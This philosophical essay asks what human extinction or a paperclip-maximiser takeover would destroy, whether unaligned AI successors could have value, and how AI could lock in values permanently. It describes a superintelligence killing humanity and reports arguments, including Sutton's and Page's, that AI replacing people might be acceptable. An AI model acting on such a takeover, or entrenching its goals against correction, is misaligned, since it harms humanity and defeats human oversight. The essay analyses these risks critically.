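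Clifton also thinks a good theory should explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. Adding up happiness doesn't explain this, because a dystopia of a trillion people whose lives are each worth 1 has ten times the total of a utopia of a billion people whose lives are each worth 100. He finds that the appeal to rational activity doesn't explain it either, and people can reason in a dystopia. Frick's view may need a similar qualification, since humanity would also survive in a prison that covered the whole Earth.

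Whether machines could carry on humanity depends partly on how humanity is defined. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns remarks that philosophers do not clearly agree on what the word means. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. A paperclip maximiser is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on that definition it could kill everyone without causing human extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, which would exclude a machine with no moral status. In Salon (2023), Torres calls the end of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction" and an end that also leaves no successor "final extinction".

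Under a wide definition of humanity, two people may both say they want to prevent human extinction even though one hopes to replace our species and the other would be horrified by that. How the replacement happened would also matter. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay on whether and how other beings might succeed us, sees nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else, but finds it hard to regard anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor.

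### Unfinished business

Some projects take many generations. People have been trying to understand the universe for thousands of years and have not finished. The historian I. F. Clarke described world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law as the unfinished business of the human race. If everyone dies, earlier generations' efforts on these projects will have fallen short of their goals.

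Parfit thought that people who care little about the mere sum of happiness could still agree with him about the two wars, because they most value the highest achievements in science, the arts and moral progress, and expect these to come in future centuries. His favourite example was his own subject, ethics. He wrote that many people have systematically studied ethics without religion only since about 1960, so it might have further to go than any other field.

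Incomplete projects give humanity a better reason to survive for a while than to survive indefinitely. If physicists one day completed their theory, that project would give us no further reason to survive, though we might have started others by then. It is also unclear why every large project deserves to be finished. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett felt that the human adventure was worth continuing, but he treated this as a personal preference rather than a principle that should persuade others.

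Machines could take over some of this work, and a paperclip maximiser might even finish part of it. A complete theory of physics would help it to make paperclips, so it might well work one out and store it. That would achieve the aim if the aim was only for the theory to exist, but not if it was for people to understand the world, because nobody would be left to read it. Peace and justice depend even more on people being there. Human extinction would end war, but peace campaigners were working for people to live without war.

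The dead may lose something too. Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, said that extinction would bring a second death to everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them. The maximiser might keep our archives for as long as they were useful, but most people who hope to be remembered want somebody to care who they were.

### What each view leaves in place

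| Reason or view | Are the deaths bad? | Is the lost future a loss? | Could machines prevent that loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Yes | No | There is none to prevent |
| Total view | Yes | Yes, in proportion to the welfare it would have contained | Yes, if their lives went well enough |
| Present work needs successors | Yes | Yes, mainly over the next few generations | For some kinds of work |
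| Humanity has final value | Yes | Yes, however many people there would have been | Only if they counted as humanity |
| Unfinished projects | Yes | Yes, until the projects are complete | For some projects |
| Pro-extinctionist view | Yes, with rare exceptions | No, the empty world is better | No, and machines that suffered would make things worse |

Several of these reasons can apply at once. Someone might regret both the chemist's failure and the end of humanity while giving no weight to trillions of possible lives.

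These differences matter in practice when safety requires sacrifices. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a paperclip catastrophe by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Adding a future of 50 billion lives, roughly the number to expect if the world always remains dangerous, raises this to 58,000. With a future of 10^30 lives, it is about 10^24. An equivalence theorist could therefore reject the precaution if it would cause 10,000 deaths in some other way, while someone who accepted the total view and the largest estimate would have to approve it almost regardless of the sacrifice. There are no comparable figures for the final value of humanity or the needs of present projects, so people who rely on them have to judge for themselves how much a small reduction in the risk is worth.

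## Could the machine's own future have value?

Estimates of what a paperclip catastrophe would destroy usually assign no value to the universe it leaves behind. The paperclips themselves are probably worth nothing, but the machine making them might enjoy its work. It might also build other minds to help, and those minds could be happy or miserable. If any of them can feel, the future after the catastrophe has positive or negative value, which makes the loss smaller or larger than those estimates.

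### Does a superintelligence need feelings?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the machine's future would probably have close to zero value. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a feature of human minds will last into the distant future mainly if something wants it to. People would presumably choose a future with happiness in it. A machine that wanted only paperclips would keep happiness, or any other experience, only if that were the most efficient way to do some job, and their best guess is that it wouldn't be.

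Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, which chose its chess moves by estimating its chance of winning. Making it feel pleasure in good positions and pain in bad ones would not have made it more efficient. On their account, pleasure and pain in animals are signals to repeat or avoid an action, and deliberate thought came later, on top of those signals. A designer starting from scratch could do without that arrangement. They also recall that many AI enthusiasts in the 2000s and 2010s thought the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, since nothing else had been shown to work. AI then developed quite differently. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that as people come to understand a mental function, they usually find more ways to perform it.

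A superintelligence that started out conscious might therefore redesign itself to work without consciousness. Even if some very deep thinking did require consciousness, a machine making tiny titanium cubes would hardly need to use most of its matter for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess, if forced to give a number, that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. They don't claim to know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious, and they wouldn't be shocked if training produced a machine that valued happiness.

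In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that consciousness may arise naturally in any sufficiently complex mind. He points out that many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with us was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are conscious, consciousness may have evolved separately in two very different nervous systems. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could also do.

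The octopus is better evidence of what evolution produces than of what a superintelligence would design, because octopuses and humans both had to learn from injury using nerve cells, and neither could rewrite its own brain. A superintelligence could try millions of designs and keep the most efficient one. But Yudkowsky and Soares have only analogies to support their view that the most efficient design feels nothing. Neither side can be confident until somebody finds out what consciousness does for the animals that have it.

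### Sympathy for alien minds

Some people would accept machines in our place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since humans succeeded earlier species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of favouring his own species over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, and reply that they themselves care about alien and artificial minds too. They call themselves cosmopolitans, meaning they respect and appreciate values very different from their own.

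Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a cosmopolitan can consistently reject the future that an alien machine prefers, because most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. If such a mind gained control of the universe, it would probably use the resources for its own purposes and leave no room for any others. They compare this with Popper's paradox of tolerance, in which people who tolerate everything may end up with no tolerance at all. A cosmopolitan could happily share a galaxy with a creature that loves only paperclips, provided the creature can't take the galaxy from everybody else.

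This is a good reason to oppose the takeover, but it doesn't show that the machine's future would be worthless. If its factories happened to contain trillions of contented minds, a cosmopolitan would have to count them as part of that future's value. The claim that the future would have no value still depends on the guess about consciousness.

Soares uses a parable to show that complexity wouldn't make such a future valuable. An engineer is sure that an AI's values will be complex, and is pleased because he values complexity. The AI then kills everyone, including young alien civilisations, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which no two puppets ever say quite the same thing. The shows are complex in the technical sense, but nobody is watching them, because even the AI has had itself taken apart so that there could be more shows.

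Another engineer in the parable remarks that people might look just as single-minded to a machine that loves titanium cubes, because we would fill every galaxy with happy civilisations and leave none for cubes. Calling the machine's future monotonous, like calling its work pointless, relies on our own standards.

### Would the machine be curious?

A more hopeful argument is that any capable agent would need something like curiosity, because a machine that never tried anything new would miss better ways of making paperclips. A paperclip maker would also have to solve hard mathematical problems, invent new technology and perhaps study any civilisations it met. A history of its career might be more interesting than any book in our libraries. On this view, it matters less whether a machine inherits the human taste for novelty, because a wide range of machines would acquire one as a means to other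 goals.

The usual reply is that exploring is worthwhile only until the machine would do better by using what it has already found. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips an hour. Testing a new method stops production for an hour and has a one in ten chance of raising output to 101 an hour. On average, the test adds 0.1 paperclips to every later hour, so it makes up for the lost 100 only if the machine has more than 1,000 hours left to use the result.

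A machine with billions of years ahead of it would keep testing for a long time. But once its method is as good as the laws of physics allow, further tests can't improve it, however much time is left. Discoveries are also easy to share. One laboratory could find the best design and send it to factories around 10^21 stars, so even a very inventive machine might spend only a tiny fraction of its resources on research.

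A paperclip maximiser's curiosity would be narrower than ours. People still play chess although computers play it better, and they learn languages that nobody has spoken for centuries. The maximiser would drop any subject that stopped helping it make paperclips. And if it had no experiences, nobody would enjoy its discoveries, as with the unconscious inventor in Yudkowsky's essay.

### Which successors would be good ones?

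In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which machines we could reasonably leave the universe to, even if they didn't share our preferences. He calls a machine a good successor if giving it control would be at least as good as taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does share our preferences and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth at least that much.

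Christiano thought that people had put very little effort into working out which AIs would make good successors, even compared with alignment. He considered the question urgent, and his best guess was that no other question in moral philosophy mattered more at the time.

He also distinguishes between an AI being able to suffer, which would mean we ought to treat it well, and its wanting things that would be good to bring about. Sympathetic people may confuse the two. A wolf can suffer, but that is no reason to put it in charge of sheep. If a conscious machine wanted to cover the galaxies with paperclips, we could have duties to it without having any reason to welcome its plan.

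Christiano thinks many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants because they picture them as children. He finds it just as realistic to picture a corporation, an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Neither comparison is exact. Unlike an AI, children share our biology, and *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* points out that corporations have no experiences and operate under laws that a state can enforce.

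To show that some unaligned AIs might be good successors, Christiano imagines a strange way of making one:

1. People simulate the evolution of life on a planet like Earth until a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours appears.
2. They find out whether its members are "nice", which includes whether they would hand control to another civilisation in the same position.
3. If they would, people show them the real world and give them control of it.

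The justification is a form of the golden rule. We might be living in such a simulation ourselves, and if so, we would want its makers to treat us this way. A paperclip maximiser would fail the second step, because it would give up control only if that led to more paperclips.

The plan has serious problems. A civilisation might pretend to be nice, and people would have to predict what it would do with real power. As *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* notes, its members would probably be able to feel pain, so the experiment could cause great suffering before any civilisation passed the test. Christiano regards a good successor as a possible plan B. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it would give people more time to think before making an irreversible choice.

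Barnett is more optimistic about the AIs that people are likely to build. He expects training on human writing to give them many human concepts of what is valuable, so he doubts that their goals will be as strange as paperclips. He also thinks a strange goal could bring real satisfaction. He doesn't see a person's desire for a luxury watch as much worthier than a machine's desire for a paperclip, and a conscious machine might enjoy getting what it wants just as much. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he goes further and says he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share all his values.

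His point about training makes a literal paperclip maximiser less likely, though he admits that an AI can learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. His point about satisfaction does apply to one, but it is unclear how much satisfaction it would have. A single mind spread over a billion galaxies might count as one very contented individual, which on most views would matter much less than a billion separate minds. The machine would create separate minds only if that were the best way to get paperclips.

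Some recent supporters of handing control to AIs set conditions that a paperclip maximiser could never meet. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, but only once the AIs are aligned, coherent, well tested and able to change their values as they reflect.

### Minds made as tools

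A future that contains conscious minds could also be worse than an empty one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for wrongs that a machine might commit against minds inside its own computations. To predict how people will behave, a superintelligence might simulate them in such detail that the simulations are conscious. It could run trillions of them, study how they react to different conditions and then delete them, as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment. After killing everyone on Earth, the machine would have less need to predict humans, but it might simulate aliens to predict their behavior.

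Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is also concerned about simpler minds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he argues that even if a rogue AI killed every animal and person, suffering would not necessarily end, because the AI would create a great deal of digital life that might matter morally. In another essay, he gives even today's programs that learn from reward and punishment a very small amount of moral weight. If systems that simple can suffer, a machine that didn't care about them might create enormous numbers of sufferers, but there might be very few if suffering requires something more unusual, such as a particular kind of self-awareness.

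Pain helps animals avoid harm, and the machine might give its robots something similar if that made them work better. It would have no reason to pity them. People are capable of pity and still often treat animals without it. Barnett observes that people seem to create conscious beings most often in order to use them, as farmers do when they raise animals for meat.

But a machine that doesn't care whether its workers suffer wouldn't necessarily make them suffer. An animal can lose its life in a moment but rarely gain anything as important so quickly, which may be one reason pain is so intense. A robot with a backup copy is in much less danger. Its maker might guide it just as well by making good work more pleasant than bad work, and nobody knows whether this would be more efficient than using pain.

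The argument that a superintelligence needs no feelings applies to pain as well as pleasure. Readers persuaded by the Deep Blue example should expect little of either in the machine's future, while those persuaded by the octopus example should take both possibilities more seriously.

### How much would these minds matter?

On the total view, the value of the machine's future depends on how many of its resources go to conscious minds and how well those minds fare. Let s be the share of resources spent on them, and w the average welfare that each unit of those resources produces. Suppose that a good future would spend half its resources on conscious minds, with an average welfare of 1. As a fraction of that good future, the machine's future is then worth

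(s × w) / (0.5 × 1) = 2sw

| Share spent on conscious minds (s) | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = −0.1 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% | −2% | −20% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | −0.02% | −0.2% |
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.00002% | −0.00002% | −0.0002% |

Welfare alone determines whether the result is positive or negative. The share has the largest effect on the size of the result, because its plausible values range from a tenth to a millionth or far less. On the Saturation View, large numbers of nearly identical workers would count for less than they do in the table, whether they were happy or miserable.

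Even the bottom row, a share of one in a million, would involve a vast number of minds. With ten billion people around each star, a good future could hold about 10^31 people at once. If each of the machine's minds used the same resources as one of those people, that share would support 2 × 10^25 of them, about 2.5 million billion times the present human population. They would hardly affect a comparison with the good future, but they could experience far more happiness or misery than all of human history has contained. A pro-extinctionist who hoped that the machine would end suffering would have good reason to worry about the two columns on the right.

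The comparison also assumes that people would otherwise create a good future, and Barnett is not sure they would. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects those who control advanced AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. The number of conscious minds in their economy, as in the machine's factories, would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were more efficient. He tentatively concludes that, by total utilitarian standards, making AIs share human preferences might do about as much harm as good. He still thinks extinction would be bad, mainly because of the deaths.

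If people would spend only 0.1 per cent of their resources on conscious minds, a machine that spent the same share on equally happy minds would match them. But if a minority who valued creating good lives as an end in itself controlled 1 per cent of the resources and used them for that purpose, they alone would spend ten times as much on conscious minds as the machine.

A future under human control might also contain many unhappy minds. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of dangerous ones. If people spent half their resources on AI workers with an average welfare of −0.1, their future would, by the same formula, be worth −10 per cent of a good one, worse than anything in the table's lower two rows. People could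 at least recognise the suffering and stop it, whereas a paperclip maximiser would stop it only if that helped to make paperclips.

A machine's goals probably matter more than any minds it creates along the way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence will want happy minds for their own sake and create a future as good as the one people would have made. Otherwise, it will spend 0.1 per cent of its resources on minds with a welfare of either 1 or −1. On average, the first possibility adds 10 per cent of the value of a good future, while the second adds or subtracts only 0.18 per cent. A literal paperclip maximiser would not want happy minds for their own sake, so on these figures its future would be worth between −0.2 and 0.2 per cent of a good one.

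## Could as much be lost with everyone still alive?

Even if nobody died, people could end up with a future far worse than the one they might have had. An early example is the false utopia Bostrom described in 2003. In 2013, he included such outcomes in a general account of catastrophe.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to destroy most of its potential for good. He sorts these risks by how they relate to technological maturity, when a civilisation has about as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

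- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody manages to rebuild it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is very bad and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them for good.

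Only extinction requires everyone to die. A lasting tyranny could produce any of the other three outcomes with billions of people still alive. On Bostrom's wide definition of humanity, the paperclip maximiser counts as flawed realisation, because it masters technology but makes nothing of worth.

All four classes require the loss to be permanent. A dark age that ends after a thousand years would not qualify, however miserable. Every tyranny so far has ended or changed, so for the classes with survivors we need reason to think a bad state of affairs could last.

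### How values could stay fixed

Rulers have often wanted value lock-in and never achieved it. They died, their heirs disagreed with them, and their officials reinterpreted old laws. According to Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, even a government officially in charge has had very limited power to monitor what goes on. That could change if people lived as software, because whoever controlled the server could watch and alter everything about them.

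Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined the possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values exactly and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, in which MacAskill summarises his own case for persistence, sets out the steps:

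1. Decision-makers write a constitution and train an AI that understands it and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give the AI enough power to enforce it.
3. They store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. They reload the original from time to time to check on the AIs then in charge.

When a new invention raises a question that a written constitution doesn't settle, judges argue about what its writers would have thought. An institution with an exact copy of a mind could start it up and ask it.

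Digital storage can be almost perfectly reliable if the copies fail independently. Suppose recording a goal takes a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. In a single copy, about a million bits would change in the first year. If the institution keeps three copies and resets each bit every year to the majority value, a bit goes wrong only when it flips in two copies in the same year, which happens to about three bits a year. With eleven copies, it would have to flip in six, and the chance of even one such error in a billion years is less than one in a trillion.

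The check compares each copy with the original but cannot test whether the original is good. If somebody noticed that the constitution permitted cruelty and edited one copy to forbid it, the next check would treat the edit as damage and undo it. An organisation that protected its goal this way would have given up correcting that goal, even if it kept improving its methods forever.

Accurate copying is easier than the other requirements. The founders must first build an AI that has the goal they intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. The institution must also defeat every rival, because it could lose a war even with perfect records. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume an institution with overwhelming power, and they think aliens might still overturn it.

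MacAskill describes other ways decisions made soon could last. A few people might gain power over the whole world, and if they were also the first people who never died, no successor would bring different ideas. People might settle distant stars under rules nobody could later revise, or design new beings and alter their own minds in lasting ways. He is "not very confident" that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

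### Small faults in a good world

A cruel regime that lasted for a billion years would obviously be a disaster. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a world almost everyone would welcome could fall very far short of how good the future could be. The essay is part of Better Futures, a series from the research organisation Forethought. The series argues that improving the futures in which people survive may matter more than making survival more likely.

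Moorhouse and MacAskill look for faults that could remain in a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives. People are free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, and can choose among many cultures. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

The population might be far too small, if each additional happy life makes the world better. The inhabitants might treat conscious software as property, or they might give it the vote, so that fast-multiplying digital minds soon outnumbered humans and took control. That would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A society might care only about blissful experience and neglect knowledge and friendship, or it might waste resources cultivating them if only experience matters. Avoiding a mistake on one moral view often means making one on another.

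People in such a world might notice nothing wrong. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or something equally bad, and Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the wrong often wasn't obvious even to its victims. They also think that the present world is a moral catastrophe by the standards of nearly every moral outlook today, from religious conservatism to socialism, though the catastrophe differs from one outlook to another.

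A single fault can have such a large effect if the goods multiply together, as happiness and beauty did in the last column of the earlier example. Suppose each good has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that people could achieve. A world that scores 0.8 on each of ten goods averages 0.8, but the product of its scores is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

| Score on every factor | Product of 5 factors | Product of 10 factors | Product of 20 factors |
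|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. With ten factors, that requires a score of about 0.93 on each.

They also calculate what futures would be worth if each factor's score were an independent random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Their figures match a product of five factors. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the rest is worth 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that much.

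The model's pessimistic result depends largely on its assumption that the factors are independent. A society that treats digital minds well might also make wise choices about population and space. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The result also depends on the assumption that each factor can fall to zero. If the worst possible mistake on any factor only halved the value of the world, the average would be about 0.24, even with independent scores. Neither change makes a great future likely, but each makes it much less rare. Nobody knows how many factors there are or how they are connected.

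Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by the gambles a person should take, which also makes some of their fractions hard to accept. If a common-sense utopia is worth 0.11, we should prefer a gamble with a 12 per cent chance of the best feasible future and an 88 per cent chance of extinction to having that utopia for certain. Most people would surely refuse. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive, and suggest that our intuitions mislead us because we imagine that the next improvement will satisfy us, then want more once we have it. That may explain why a good world seems closer to perfect than it is, but it doesn't account for people's reluctance to risk everyone's life for a perfect one.

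A future that achieves a small fraction of its potential value can still contain an enormous amount of it. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reply says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren but might be at least as good as our own world with all its pain removed. A paperclip maximiser's future would be barren, and comparing the two by percentages tends to hide this difference.

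### Theories that are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if it counts only a narrow range of futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. The total view is fussy about size. 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The total view is probably also fussy about content, because the most efficient way of turning matter into wellbeing may be far better than almost any other.

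A ceiling on value sometimes solves this problem. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star contains 1 unit of good, and that the formula x/(x + 1) converts amounts of good and bad into value. The utopia is then worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling of 1. Suppose also that people settle all 10²¹ stars in reach, and that two of those stars are each as bad as the utopia is good. The result depends on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the formula.

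- If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad about 0.67. The whole future is worth 0.33, less than the single utopia.
- If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, two stars hardly matter and the future is worth almost 1.

Summing good and bad separately makes the view give overwhelming weight to removing every trace of suffering. Summing them together makes it easygoing, but then a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of joy would cancel out, and adding one happy solar system would lift the whole from worthless to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are few and not very plausible. Someone who finds both implications strange might reasonably conclude instead that we shouldn't trust such formulas in cases so far from experience.

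The choice of theory can reverse practical advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with a bold one. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. On their illustrative figures, if a view sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, the cautious plan scores about 0.05 and the bold plan 0.6, assuming dystopia means the worst feasible future. If a view limits both good and bad, the cautious plan scores 0.77 and the bold plan 0.6. If it limits good but hardly limits bad, the cautious plan still scores 0.77, but the bold plan scores about −999. For someone unsure which view is right, the best plan depends on how she weighs the views, and philosophers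 have no agreed way to do that.

### Paperclippers to each other

People usually cite Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile as a reason to keep the future in human hands. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the claim should apply to machines but not to other humans. If strong optimisation for slightly wrong values ruins the future, and people's values differ slightly, then most people's ideal futures should be ruinous by most other people's standards.

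Carlsmith has friends who would be content with one perfect experience repeated for ever, or with a life of happy illusions in a machine. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers relative to Yudkowsky. Two groups of utilitarians who disagreed only about the exact nature of the best pleasure might also be paperclip maximisers relative to each other, each filling the galaxies with something the other thought almost worthless.

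In everyday life, people with different moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such theories to San Francisco railway lines that share a route through the city and then split towards distant suburbs. The choice of line matters only beyond the shared route, and a civilisation able to rearrange galaxies could go far beyond the everyday cases on which the theories agree.

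If every difference in values is fatal, the argument leads to the absurd conclusion that I can trust only myself with the future, and only as I am today, since a book or a love affair might change my values by tomorrow. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips if they had total power, and he uses the argument to show that its premises need more care. One reply is that human values overlap enough to keep most of what matters, but then the same might be true of an AI trained on human writing. Another is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a strong and so far undefended empirical hypothesis.

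People have never needed identical values to live together, because none of them could impose their ideal on everyone else. Carlsmith suggests that the danger depends as much on the balance of power as on the values. Good values need some power to protect them, but not total control. A commenter on the essay adds that population growth constantly brings in people who don't share our values and reduces our share of power, yet hardly anyone thinks their own life would be better if Earth had a tenth as many people.

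### Agreement and trade

Even if the best futures are a small target, people might hit it by aiming. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's next essay, compares the task to building an aeroplane. Hardly any arrangement of metal will fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them.

The essay argues that most people are unlikely to come to agree about what is good. People now agree on wanting health and wealth because both serve almost any purpose, but that agreement may fade once everyone has plenty of them. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. AI advisers might help people reason without leading them to the same conclusions. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too strange to act on, and if there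 are none, it is hard to see what would make everyone agree.

Wealth might make people more generous, since someone who has everything she wants for herself can give away the rest at little sacrifice. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

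Trade looks more promising because it doesn't require people to agree about values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority hold the total view. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they cared about. Groups might also share resources, as when people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom create beings with plenty of both.

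These bargains fail when two groups want as much as possible of different things. If they disagree about the most valuable use of an atom, no mixture will satisfy both, and neither can give way without a large loss. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over their share of the stars. If suffering outweighs happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good in the universe. Bargaining also helps a moral view only if somebody with power holds it, which becomes less likely as fewer people share power.

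MacAskill once estimated that, if people survive, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The case for trade and agreement moved his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and further work then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent.

On the higher figure, the future we would have if we survived is worth, on average, 10 per cent of the best feasible future. A paperclip catastrophe would destroy that 10 per cent, but people would have missed the other 90 per cent anyway, with nobody killed. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the value if people survive. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, that is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising the chance to 90 per cent adds 0.01, while raising the value from 10 to 20 per cent adds 0.08. So if MacAskill is right, more can be lost with everyone alive than through their deaths. However, this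 comparison measures loss against the best feasible future and relies on a number that he reached by judgement.

### Signs of sameness

Some researchers look for early signs of lock-in by studying how people use language models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. The danger is that everybody mistakes this repetition for independent confirmation.

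Suppose a hundred people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, and their average guess is 60. An assistant tells them the average, each person moves a tenth of the way towards it, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds, the spread of their estimates has shrunk to 12 per cent of its original size, but the average is still 60. A hundred people now seem to have independently confirmed the wrong answer, although nobody has learned anything about the quantity.

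Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations in which language models played the agents, and with records of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. In the records, the variety of concepts fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. A more uniform style of answering could also reduce the variety without changing anyone's beliefs.

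Other studies find that different models write similar things. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. The models came from different companies, so using several of them may add less variety than one would expect.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 participants to write very short stories, some without help and others with access to one or several ideas from GPT-4. The 600 readers tended to rate the stories with AI help as more creative, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied. Individual choices could lead a whole civilisation towards a monoculture in a similar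 way.

None of these studies observed lock-in, which would require people's values to narrow and then stay fixed even when they met good reasons to change. Using the same two stock metaphors doesn't mean sharing a morality, and a writer who has borrowed an AI's idea for one story can ignore the AI when writing the next. To test for lock-in, researchers could randomly assign people different assistants, follow them for several years and see whether their opinions still responded to new evidence.

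### Can survivors get out again?

Permanence would be welcome if the values were good. Someone who could make the ban on slavery permanent would have a strong reason to do it, and a society that never made any value permanent might drift into accepting slavery again. People could also make a procedure permanent and leave the outcome open, for instance by protecting free speech and elections while allowing laws to change. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill similarly wants people to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, instead of aiming at anyone's present idea of perfection. Rules that protected such a state could, like a constitution, block good changes along with bad ones.

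Survivors would also have a very long time in which a bad regime could end. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) responds to people who think that the effects of our choices, with the main exception of extinction, will fade over long periods. Suppose that a bad regime has a one in a million chance of collapsing in any century, and that people could live on Earth for another ten million centuries. The regime would last a million centuries on average, which would cause immense misery but take up only a tenth of the time available. If the chance were one in a billion, the regime would have only about a 1 per cent chance of ending before the Earth became uninhabitable.

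Lock-in would have to leave almost no room for change to destroy as much of the future as a paperclip maximiser would. Exact copying and automatic enforcement are worrying because they might make that possible. Some of the damage would also outlast the regime, since its successors could not restore the stars it had used up or give better lives to the people who had lived under it.

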